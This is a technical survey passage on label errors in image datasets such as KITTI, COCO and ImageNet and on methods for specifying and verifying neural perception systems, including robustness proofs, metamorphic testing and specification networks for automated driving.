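Some networks detect things that people can't see. For example, they can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists can't do. Annotators couldn't have supplied the labels or graded the results, but researchers could do both using patients' records.

The situation is harder when the labels come only from people and the system may have become more accurate than those people. A system can surpass its labellers because training on many labels can average out scattered mistakes. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had five people reassess the candidate labels for each doubtful test image and combined their answers with the Dawid-Skene model. On images where a network disagreed with the original label and the new labels supported only one of the two, recent networks were right more often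 than the original labels. The raters chose only among labels that networks had proposed or that ImageNet already used, which may have helped the networks somewhat.

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) asked whether anyone can show that a system is more accurate than human annotators when the true answers are unknown. Their method computes an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the system's. If the system's lower bound exceeds the annotator's upper bound, the system must be more accurate than the average annotator.

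The upper bound comes from how often annotators agree. Two annotators agree whenever both are right. If one being right makes it no less likely that the other is, the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs of K annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves, gives

average accuracy ≤ U = √( (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(annotators i and j agree) ).

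The three annotators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, so any two of them agree on 82% of the images. Of the nine pairs, three match an annotator with themselves and always agree, and the other six agree 82% of the time. The average agreement is therefore 88%, and U is its square root, 93.8%. This is slightly above the annotators' true accuracy, as it should be.

The lower bound is the system's ordinary test score L, its rate of agreement with the combined human label. This bound requires a stronger assumption, that where the combined label is wrong, the system must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Cases where the system is right and the label is wrong are then at least as common as cases where both give the same wrong answer, so the system's true accuracy is at least L.

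Suppose a system is right 99% of the time, independently of the three annotators, whose majority is right 97.2% of the time. It agrees with the majority on 96.3% of the images, which is more than 93.8%, so the method certifies it as better than the average annotator. A system with an accuracy of 95% would agree with the majority on only 92.5% of the images and would not be certified, even though it too is better than the annotators. Both bounds are conservative as long as the assumptions hold.

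The assumption behind the lower bound is the one most likely to fail, because training rewards a network for copying the majority, including its mistakes. Suppose that a large panel labels images of which 80% are clear and 20% foggy. Each annotator is right on 95% of the clear images but only 30% of the foggy ones, where most people overlook the pedestrian. Their average accuracy is 82%. The majority is right on practically all clear images and wrong on practically all foggy ones, so a network that reproduces the majority perfectly has an accuracy of 80%, slightly below the average annotator. Yet its test score is 100%, while U, calculated from the annotators' disagreements, is about 92%. The method would class the network as superhuman because it reproduces the majority's errors, including missing the pedestrian in practically all foggy images.

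Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten people looked at 100 generated images for each task and picked the most common colour or shape among 20 to 40 objects. On average, they were right 83.6% of the time about colours and 54.2% about shapes. Both assumptions held. But the networks in this check were trained on separately generated images with known answers, so the check doesn't cover networks that have learned human mistakes, which is the case where the method is most likely to fail.

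The group then applied the method to two collections of labelled text. On one, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the best system scored 91.9%, against an upper bound of 90.4% for the average annotator. The group reported a confidence of 0.9999 that the system was better, but calculated it from a lower estimate of the annotators' accuracy, 87.9%, which leaves out the self-pairs. With the proven bound of 90.4%, the same formula gives a confidence of only about 0.7. The lower estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound when annotators differ in skill. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right 60% of the time on a two-class question, they agree on 60% of the items, so the estimate is √0.6, or 77%, which is below their average accuracy of 80%.

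A valid certificate would also show less than the word "superhuman" suggests. It compares the system with a random annotator, not with the best one or a panel, and it doesn't show in which disagreements the system was right. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers wherever possible to check the assumptions. A biopsy can often supply them for tumours, and a second sensor for pedestrians. For a cartoon face there is nothing to collect beyond people's judgements, so a system can't be better than people in general.

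## How accurate the labels are and what errors do to test scores

If labels are evidence about a scene, some of them will be wrong. Researchers can estimate how many by having people relabel the same images more carefully. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) did this for two widely used datasets of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC.

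### Labelling four datasets again

The group divided the work into small tasks for paid crowdworkers:

1. Three annotators in turn searched each image for one class at a time and put a point on every object they found, including doubtful ones. Each saw the earlier points and added what was missing.
2. Two annotators in turn drew or corrected a tight box around each marked object.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a class for the object in the box, or answered "can't solve". Some objects received as many as 44 votes.
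4. Experts removed duplicate boxes.

The votes give every object a soft label. To compare the new labels with the old ones, the group counted an object if more than half of its votes went to one class. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators only added objects to the existing labels. The project paid for 5,000 hours of annotation.

The table shows the number of objects before and after, and the objects missing from the original labels as a percentage of the original count. The strict count includes only missing objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose class had at least 80% of the votes.

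| Dataset | Original objects | New objects | Change | Missing, all sizes | Missing, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 8.4% | 3.6% |

The KITTI figure includes differences in labelling rules as well as mistakes. KITTI's makers marked some regions "don't care" and labelled nothing inside them, while the new annotators labelled everything they could see. Of the 22,710 objects missing from the original labels, 71% lie in these regions, and about 80% are less than 25 pixels tall. The other 6,650 missing objects lie outside the regions, and only 397 of those meet the strict conditions, which is 1% of KITTI's original count.

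COCO similarly let annotators draw one "crowd" box around a group, so a bowl of carrots or a shelf of books might have a single label. When new annotators marked each item separately, the number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039.

The strict count is a fairer measure of carelessness but not always the right one for safety. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 40 pixels high at about 30 metres, so the strict count leaves out people a car in town may need to brake for.

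On the strict count, missing objects are the most common label error only in Cityscapes, although Penquitt and colleagues call them the main source of label errors. In the other three datasets, badly placed boxes are more common than missing ones, for example 9.5% against 7.3% in COCO. Wrong classes are rare in all four datasets, at 1.2% or less on the strict count.

The new labels also miss objects. Experts searched 600 images from each dataset (500 from Cityscapes) for objects that the labels had missed. The original KITTI labels missed 41.5% of visible objects, and the new ones missed 11.6%. The rate fell from 18.6% to 9.3% for Pascal VOC, from 13.1% to 6.1% for COCO, and from 11.1% to 3.8% for Cityscapes. The COCO result is hard to reconcile with the object counts, because adding the missing 13.1% would increase the total by about 15%, not 40%. The experts may have treated crowd boxes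 differently from the annotators.

The new annotators also missed objects that the original annotators had found. In COCO, 3,057 of the original boxes had no match in the new labels, and reviewers judged two thirds of these to be valid. The 11 votes did not make the classes measurably more accurate either. In samples of about 200 objects per dataset, clear class errors made up 1.4% to 3.9% of the original labels and 3.0% to 4.4% of the new ones, and chance could explain the differences.

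### New labels, new rankings

The group then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives their mAP on KITTI, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The new labels here are those with at least 80% agreement.

| Detector | Trained on KITTI's labels? | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
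| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | No | 9.3 | 9.6 |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings remain largely stable, which is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, where only adjacent detectors swapped places. But Grounding DINO, which takes class names as text, rose from fourth to second on Cityscapes and from fourth to first on KITTI.

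Part of the explanation is that a correct box around an unlabelled car counts as a false alarm, but counts as a success once the car is labelled. The detectors trained on KITTI had learned to leave such cars out, so these cars count as misses under the new labels. Training RT-DETR-L on the new labels instead raised its score on them by 34.1 points and lowered its score on the old ones by 44.0.

Small, distant cars can't explain all of the change, because RT-DETR-L's score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4, while Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5. KITTI had no published labelling policy, so the group wrote its own after studying the existing labels. The two sets of labels probably differ in box placement or class boundaries as well as in which objects they omit. The scores therefore don't show which detector is better at detecting objects. The group acknowledges that an independent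 comparison of the trained detectors would need a third set of labels or another task.

### ImageNet after several corrections

ImageNet has been through more of these checks than any other dataset. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) cites an early estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that put its label error rate at 5.83%. Beyer and colleagues found that by 2020, where the strongest networks disagreed with the original labels, the networks were right more often.

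The original score had also become a weaker sign of progress. Each extra point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 extra points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the networks in that study, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Like Tsipras and colleagues, Beyer and colleagues suspect that networks had learned which objects ImageNet tends to label. Most images labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A system that picked one of the correct classes at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two of the strongest networks matched it 71% of the time.

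Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that one large network made on 20,000 images with already corrected labels. A panel of five reviewers examined 676 mistakes and stopped counting 298 of them (44%) as mistakes, because the network's answer was right or unclear, or the label was faulty. In one case, the network had called a yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found the same car model and number plate design. These corrections raised the network's measured accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The panel considered 41% of the remaining mistakes obvious to anyone who knew the classes.

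Studies that correct ImageNet's labels often disagree with each other. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared the labels from earlier studies of the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as a test set. More than one study had reviewed 57.2% of these images. The studies gave identical labels to only 33% of all 50,000, which is fewer than six in ten of the images that more than one study had reviewed.

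Much of this disagreement comes from the classes. The class "tiger cat" should contain striped domestic cats, but it includes many tigers, which have their own class. The training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, but the validation images show only kayaks, so a network that can tell the two boats apart will lose points.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, revised the class definitions while relabelling all 50,000 ImageNet images in their study with seven trained annotators. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show no object from any ImageNet class. A third of the images show objects from several classes.

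This figure depends on who relabels the images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with those of Beyer and colleagues, leaving out images about which the annotators were unsure. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of images according to the new labels, and for 15.7% according to Beyer and colleagues' 2020 labels. The two sets agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label is right.

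### Benchmarks made of failures

Wrong labels are also more common in some test sets than in others. When scores on a benchmark become very high, researchers often build a harder one from the images that current models get wrong. This can also pick out mislabelled images, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo measured the size of this effect.

He used 103 classifiers, including a main group of 66 networks trained with ImageNet's labels. All 66 failed on 1,892 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. His figures imply that all 66 networks failed on about one in five mislabelled images, but only one in sixty correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the 1,892 images showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark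 would want.

The published benchmark ImageNet-Hard used a selection of this kind. Half of its images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, none of the accepted answers is correct. When Guo added the relabelled classes to the accepted answers, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. This scoring still gives credit for wrong original labels. When he accepted only the relabelled classes, on the images that contain one, the same model's accuracy rose by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model lost credit for naming objects that weren't there, which offset most of its gain from the new answers. The ranking changed little, and no top-ten model moved more than two places.

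Selecting images that models misclassify doesn't always give the finished benchmark a higher rate of wrong labels. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images of single objects after this selection. One annotator found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample, which is no higher than the rate in ImageNet itself.

### When the labels have more errors than the system

The effect of label errors on a test score is easiest to calculate for a question with two answers, such as whether a frame shows a pedestrian. Let e be the system's true error rate and h the share of wrong labels, and suppose that the two kinds of error are independent. The test records an error in two situations. Either the system is wrong and the label right, which has probability e(1 − h), or the system is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − e)h. If both are wrong, they give the same answer and the test records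 a success. The observed error rate is therefore

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)h = e + h − 2eh.

Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong, a low rate by the standards of the datasets above.

| True error rate | Observed error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.980% |
| 0.1% | 1.098% |
| 0.01% | 1.010% |
| 0 | 1.000% |

When a system's true error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, its observed error rate hardly changes, because nearly all the recorded errors come from wrong labels.

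Anyone who knows h can reverse the formula and calculate

e = (observed rate − h) / (1 − 2h).

But a small uncertainty about h becomes a large one about e. If the observed rate is 1.098%, the true error rate is about 0.15% if h is 0.95%, and about 0.05% if h is 1.05%. To measure a very low error rate this way, engineers must know the labels' error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Relabelling can't provide that precision when the results of two careful efforts differ on 14% of the images.

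Independent errors at least make a system look worse than it is, as long as most of its answers and most of the labels are right. Correlated errors can make it look better. Without the assumption of independence, the observed rate is

e + h − 2b,

where b is the share of images on which the system and the label are both wrong. If each is wrong on 1% of images and they are always the same images, b is also 1% and the observed error rate is zero. Knowing h no longer helps, because the correction also requires b. To measure b, engineers would have to know where the labels are wrong, and then they could simply correct them.

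The results of Volkov and colleagues can be used to check roughly how often such errors coincide. When they relabelled the images, they found 4,150 that had a wrong original label but contained an object from another ImageNet class. They also tested EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels. Its answers matched the original labels on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images that contain an object from any ImageNet class. At most 42,570 of these matches were correct answers on properly labelled images. On the remaining 1,370 or so, about a third of the mislabelled images, EVA-02 must have given the same wrong answer as the label. If its errors were random across the 1,000 classes, there would be about four such matches.

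Some of these matches may come from confusion between similar animals, since a snake that misled an annotator could also mislead a network. Whatever the cause, a model that repeats a label error is marked correct, so neither error shows in the score. EVA-02 gained points on some images and lost them on others when the labels were corrected, so its accuracy barely changed (91.33% on the original labels and 91.38% on the corrected ones). GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and the same calculation gives no sign that it repeated the original errors.

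### Labels made by models

Models increasingly help to produce the labels, which creates another way for errors to coincide. Suppose a carmaker uses a large model to label its recorded drives, because people would take too long, and then trains the smaller network in its cars on those labels. The large model is wrong about pedestrians in 2% of the frames and the small one in 3%. If both are wrong in the same 1.8% of frames, only the small model is wrong in 1.2% and only the large one in 0.2%. A test against the large model's labels counts just these disagreements, so it shows an error rate of 1.4%, less than half the true 3%.

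Having people check the labels reduces this risk. In the latest ImageNet relabelling, annotators saw a list of likely classes from one model and boxes suggested by another, which they could accept, change or ignore. In a second round, which was still under way when the paper appeared, they saw predictions from stronger multimodal models. Segment Anything 3 (SAM 3), a model that locates and outlines objects, supplied the boxes. Volkov and colleagues recommend combining people and models because neither is reliable enough alone. On a set of difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time and rejected it in the rest.

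Suggested labels influence the people who check them, however. Penquitt and colleagues measured this by showing annotators the same objects with and without a proposed class. For kitchen items in COCO, the proposed class received 90% of the votes when annotators saw the proposal and 73% when they didn't. They found no such effect for vehicles and people in KITTI, perhaps because these are easier to tell apart. If a model proposes the classes, this influence leads annotators to confirm some of its mistakes as labels.

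Developers can also have models search for errors in existing labels. On KITTI, the best overall method was to review the highest-confidence boxes that Grounding DINO had drawn where no label existed. This found 62% of the label errors, and 57% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. On the other three datasets it found between 44% and 54%, with more false alarms. In earlier work on KITTI's pedestrians alone, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) found that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. Such searches can improve a dataset with little effort, but they can't show that few errors remain, because they overlook objects that the detector also misses.

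People don't agree perfectly on labels, so a model can't be expected to either. In the four-dataset study, three experts rated about 200 objects per dataset as clearly, possibly or not belonging to a proposed class. Crowdworkers had doubted half of these objects. A single expert's rating matched the average of all three 72% of the time on COCO, 74% on KITTI and 83% on Cityscapes and Pascal VOC. The crowdworkers' combined votes matched that average less often, for 63% to 78% of the objects. The average includes each expert's own rating, which makes the experts look somewhat more consistent than they are.

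Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a label is right. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 and an image-text model from another family gave the same answer for an ImageNet image, the new human labels contradicted that answer in 4.7% of cases. Some of these may be annotator mistakes, but the rate is far too high to treat agreement between two models as proof in a safety test.

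Guo used two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models reported an error. On images that classifiers had failed on, the models found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of their reports were correct. They found only 47% of the wrong labels on random ImageNet images, and one of the 14 that a human annotator had identified on ImageNet-A. The true number on ImageNet-A is uncertain because there was only one annotator, who had missed 4 of 14 known errors in a control test. Still, anyone relying on the two models would have concluded that ImageNet-A was much cleaner than it is.

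Volkov and colleagues warn that when models label the benchmarks they are later tested on, the score may measure consistency with the labelling model rather than ability. A carmaker can look for mistakes that the labels and the tested model share by having people label a random sample of frames without seeing any model's answer. This is slower than checking a model's labels. In Penquitt and colleagues' study, annotators took about twice as long to choose a class when they had no proposal to confirm.

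## Requirements that go beyond the listed examples

Even a dataset with no label errors gives the right answer only for the images in it. Engineers have tried several ways to specify what a system must do with other images. Most of these methods link a new image to something already available, such as a similar labelled image, test subjects' answers or a second network, so examples or people still determine part of the target function f*.

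### Partial specifications

A partial specification is a constraint that every correct input-output pair must satisfy but that does not fix the output for every input. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes that developers write down the strongest partial specification they can find for each safety requirement, together with requirements for the dataset. One form has a precondition on the image I and a postcondition on the image and the output F(I):

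for every I, if I satisfies the precondition, then (I, F(I)) must satisfy the postcondition.

Suppose the precondition is that the road is flat and that a level camera is 1.4 metres above it. If a person's feet appear v pixels below the horizon, then by the camera equation a person h metres tall appears hv/1.4 pixels tall. The postcondition could then require any "pedestrian" box whose bottom edge is 100 pixels below the horizon to be between 57 and 171 pixels tall, to allow for people from 0.8 to 2.4 metres tall. A program can check this on any image without needing a label. The check would catch a lamp post reported as a pedestrian, but not a dustbin of plausible size or a pedestrian the network missed.

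The other form relates the outputs for two images. An invariant is a change g to the image that must leave the output alone:

F(g(I)) = F(I).

Salay and Czarnecki give the example of moving everything in the image one pixel to the right, which shouldn't affect whether it shows a pedestrian. With an equivariant, the output has to change in a matching way:

F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)).

Mirroring an image, for instance, must also mirror the boxes a detector draws on it. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, a box from column 200 to column 260 must move to columns 740 to 800.

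The invariant about moving the image is too strong if taken literally. Shifting a picture 1,000 pixels wide by one pixel 1,000 times pushes every pedestrian out of it, yet the invariant would still require the answer "pedestrian". Adding snow a few flakes at a time causes the same problem, because the picture eventually turns white. A usable invariant needs a limit on how much the image may change, and nobody has a formula for that limit for snow.

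Within such limits, partial specifications are useful throughout development. Developers can add artificial snow to labelled photographs and keep the labels, which gives them more training images. They can also choose a type of network designed to handle shifted images well, or run a monitor in the car that raises an alarm when an output breaks a rule. Salay and Czarnecki use the term "known unknowns" for images whose labels follow from those of known examples, and admit that it is less clear what to do about other images.

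### Testing without new labels

Metamorphic testing uses invariants and equivariants as test oracles. The tester runs the network on an image and on a transformed copy, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either image, so a carmaker can use unlabelled recordings of drives.

If the relation holds for f*, a mismatch means at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Suppose artificial rain changes a detector's answer on 60 of 1,000 unlabelled frames. The detector must then have made at least 60 errors in 2,000 answers, an error rate of at least 3%.

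Matching outputs prove much less, because a detector that always reports an empty road passes every invariance test. So does one that misses wheelchair users in both sunshine and rain. The relations group images that must share an answer, but labels are still needed to specify the answer for each group.

### Neighbourhoods of labelled images

Local robustness, the usual subject of formal verification, is an invariant with a fixed limit on the change. Every image within a distance ε of a labelled image x must get the same class as x:

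F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The distance ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Huang and colleagues justify the requirement by assuming that a person would put all images in the region in the same class, and they leave the user to choose a region where this is true. Their software searches the region systematically. It found slightly altered photographs of cars that a network classified as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse.

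A proof of local robustness covers far more images than any test could. In a 2021 verification competition, the largest ε for the MNIST digits was 0.05, which allows each pixel to change by up to 12 of 255 grey levels. Each of the 784 pixels can then take at least 13 values, so the neighbourhood of a single image contains more than 10^873 images.

The requirement can't apply around every possible image, though. Twenty steps of 0.05 are enough to turn any image into any other, so all images would have to be in the same class. Verifiers therefore need a list of images to start from, which they usually take from the dataset.

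Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this approach "data as specification" and argue that it overfits because it certifies only inputs near the listed images. They found that even the closest two MNIST images in each class were clearly more than 0.05 apart, so certified neighbourhoods of the training images covered none of the test images.

The choice of distance explains much of this result. If someone writes the same digit one pixel further to the right, some pixels change from black to white, which puts the two images at the greatest possible distance from each other. The neighbourhoods therefore leave out many harmless changes. Making them larger doesn't help, because they soon include images that the network gets wrong. Geng and colleagues show an image that the network classified as an 8, although it is at a distance of 0.2 from a training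 image of a 1.

### Patterns inside the network

Geng and colleagues propose to describe a class by what happens inside the network instead of by distances between images. In the networks they studied, each neuron is either active, with a positive output, or inactive. They ran all training images of a digit through the network and recorded how often each neuron was active. The neural activation pattern of the digit then consists of two lists:

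- neurons that were active for at least a share δ of the images;
- neurons that were active for at most a share 1 − δ.

An image follows the pattern if it activates every neuron on the first list and none on the second. Lowering δ puts more neurons on the lists, which makes the pattern stricter. The table shows how many MNIST test images followed the pattern for the digit 1.

| δ | Images of a 1 (out of 1,135) | Images of other digits |
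|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ at 0.99, a verification program called Marabou proved that the network classifies as a 1 every possible image that follows the pattern. This theorem covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%), while the neighbourhoods cover none. The other digits' patterns cover 71% to 82% of their test images.

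The problem is that the pattern comes from the network it is used to check. Suppose the network responds to a narrow 7 exactly as it does to a 1. The 7 then follows the pattern for 1, and the theorem correctly predicts that the network will call it a 1. The proof shows that the network is consistent with itself, whether its answers are right or wrong.

The test labels give an idea of how often this happens. With δ at 0.99, the ten patterns produced 24 cases in which an image followed the pattern of a digit other than its label. Geng and colleagues suspect that the labels are wrong in such cases, and show an image labelled 7 that fits their pattern for 1 and could also look like a 1 to a person. They may well be right, but a person has to look at the image to check. They describe the pattern as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. However, it defines what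 this network treats as a 1, and only human labels can show whether that is correct.

The patterns could still be useful in operation, since software can flag any image that follows none of them as unfamiliar. However, the proofs are harder to obtain for larger networks. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the group took seven cases where the network was known to fail and multiplied the original distance by ten. When images also had to follow a pattern, the group obtained proofs for three of the seven, each ruling out only one wrong class. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the least restrictive pattern that still guarantees the class. Its method can estimate such patterns for larger networks, but formally verifying them remains impractical.

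### How much frost people can see through

Human performance can also supply the missing limit on an invariant. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how far they could degrade an image before people's answers got worse, and required networks to handle the same range of degradation.

They selected the kinds of degradation from two software collections, using a checklist of hazards in computer vision. This left eight transformations: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise. The settings of these transformations aren't comparable, and the same setting can ruin one image and improve another. Brightening helps in a dark image but hides objects in a bright one. The group therefore expressed all changes on one scale of visual change,

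Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered image. Δv is set to zero if the change is invisible or improves the image.

About 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk then saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered whether they showed a car. For each transformation, the group used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an altered copy of each. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The group used the 80,000 answers to estimate two limits for each transformation, at the points where people's performance became significantly worse. The first limit, t_c, is based on the accuracy of the answers, and the second, t_p, on whether answers matched those for the original. For frost, t_c is 0.84 and t_p is 0.91.

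The limits lead to two requirements for a network:

- **Correctness-preservation.** The network's accuracy on images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least as high as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation.** On images with Δv ≤ t_p, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does on the least altered images.

The group tested 13 image classifiers, some on ImageNet and others on CIFAR-10, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The failures varied widely in size. On ImageNet, frost within the human limit lowered ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars from 99.57% to 99.07%, and the best network's from 99.74% to 99.54%. On CIFAR-10, where the limit was stricter, one network's accuracy fell from 99.48% to 94.14%.

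The verdict on the ImageNet networks reflects the statistical test more than the networks themselves. Random noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, from 99.53% to 99.08%, and the group estimated the standard deviation of this difference at 0.61 points. With that much uncertainty, a network passes only if its accuracy is at least 1.0 point higher on noisy images than on the originals, which would require an accuracy above 100%. Several of these networks met the prediction-preservation requirement on average, when the confidence margin is left out. The larger drops on CIFAR-10 are better evidence that networks fail where people don't.

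Checking both requirements was worthwhile. Of the six networks compared, one lost the least accuracy under random noise but ranked only fifth for keeping its answers unchanged. It must have corrected some errors while making new ones, which can't be detected from an accuracy score.

The method still needs labels for the original images, because correctness-preservation compares the network's answers with f*. Prediction-preservation needs no labels, but a network that answers "car" for every image satisfies it. Both requirements are relative to the network's performance on the original images, so a network that recognises 60% of cars in clear weather is allowed to recognise 60% in frost.

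Setting the limit at human tolerance also assumes that human performance is the right baseline. The performance measured here was that of people who saw a still image for a fifth of a second, not of drivers watching the road. A car meant to be safer than a human driver may have to recognise a pedestrian through more frost than people can. The limits also apply only to one task and one kind of image. For frost, t_c was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and its own cameras.

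### A second network as the specification

None of these methods can express a requirement such as "brake when a stop sign appears", because the condition would have to describe all stop signs in pixels. This is the grounding problem again. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let another network stand in for the condition. They train a specification network g only to recognise stop signs, and require of the driving network f that

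if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Both networks are sequences of arithmetic operations, so a verification program can combine them into one set of equations and inequalities. It then searches for an image on which g detects a stop sign and f doesn't brake. If it shows that no such image exists, the requirement holds for all images, not just those in a test set.

Xie and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which f had to name a digit or traffic sign whenever g recognised it. The networks had three hidden layers of 5 to 12 neurons each, and the images of traffic signs were only 16 by 16 pixels. For the traffic signs, the program proved the requirement every time. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every case but one, in which it ran out of time. A proof of this kind can be empty, though, because if g never answers "yes", the requirement is true of any driving network.

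The requirement is only as reliable as g, which learned to recognise stop signs from labelled examples. If g and the network being checked both overlook signs covered in stickers, the proof succeeds even though the car won't stop for them. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend giving g a different structure and training it on different data, and suggest that regulators or testing companies could publish such networks. A shared reference would at least let a carmaker and its suppliers agree on what they are checking. But two networks can still fail on the same difficult images, even if they were trained on different ones.

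Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied an earlier version of the idea to an Audi network that turns camera images into the next point for the car to steer towards. They trained a small detector for right-hand bends, which takes its input from neurons near the driving network's output, so the verification program could ignore the earlier layers. The program proved that the network never directs the car far to the left in a right-hand bend, provided that those neurons stay within the range seen in training, which a monitor in the car has to check. It could not prove that the network never directs the car straight on in such a bend.

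The proof also assumes that the small detector is always right. If γ is the probability that an image shows a bend that the detector misses, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, and estimating γ requires labelled images. The detector didn't work for some conditions. When Cheng and colleagues trained it to recognise vehicles in neighbouring lanes, it did hardly better than chance, probably because the driving network had already discarded that information.

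Recent work has mostly dealt with the tools. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the standard file formats could refer to only one network at a time, so they could not express requirements that use a specification network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) makes the main format for such requirements more expressive and defines its meaning exactly. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) finds that exact solvers like the one Xie and colleagues used cannot handle large images and networks, and calculates approximate bounds instead. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compresses each image into a few numbers, eight in one example, and uses them to state conditions such as "the image indicates a right turn".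 Better tools make the proofs more practical, but the compressed representation, like a specification network, is still learned from examples.

### Requirements in words

Vision-language models offer a way to write such conditions without training a new network for each. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of captioned images to turn images and texts into comparable lists of 512 numbers. The more similar the lists for an image and for "a photo containing wheels", the more strongly CLIP associates the image with wheels. Requirements can then compare concepts, for example:

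if the network answers "truck", then wheels > ears.

The image must be more strongly associated with wheels than with ears. To apply this requirement to another network, the group fitted a linear formula that translates the network's internal numbers into CLIP's. A solver then had to consider only this formula and the network's last layer, and took at most a few seconds per requirement.

The proofs are sound only if CLIP's representation of wheels matches our concept of them and the translation is accurate. Mangal and colleagues checked how CLIP represents the concepts using labelled test images. For trucks, comparisons like the one above were nearly always correct, except those involving the concept "text". The translation was less exact, accounting for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers. In one case CLIP correctly classified an image as a plane, but after translation the image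 was classified as a ship, the same mistake the tested network made.

Even if the concepts were read perfectly, the requirement would leave much of the task unspecified. A network that classifies every bus as a truck can satisfy it, because buses have wheels and no ears. The requirement tests whether the network's answer has a sensible basis. Distinguishing a bus from a truck still depends on labels, and the meaning of "wheels" depends on the captioned images used to train CLIP.

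Words can also describe what happens over time. *NeuroStrata* (2025) translates a description of a traffic scene into a formula of temporal logic, which can express that one event eventually follows another. Training then penalises the network to the extent that its output conflicts with the formula. This can teach the network which sequences of events are required, but it still has to recognise the objects named in the formula.

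### Only as accurate as the controller needs

A vehicle's perception system only has to be accurate enough to keep the vehicle safe. A perception contract states how accurate that is. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines the contract for a particular vehicle, controller and set of safe states. For each true state, the contract gives a range that the perception system's output must fall within, at least in some part of the environment. If the vehicle stays in the safe states whenever the outputs are within this range, engineers can prove the whole system safe without analysing the network.

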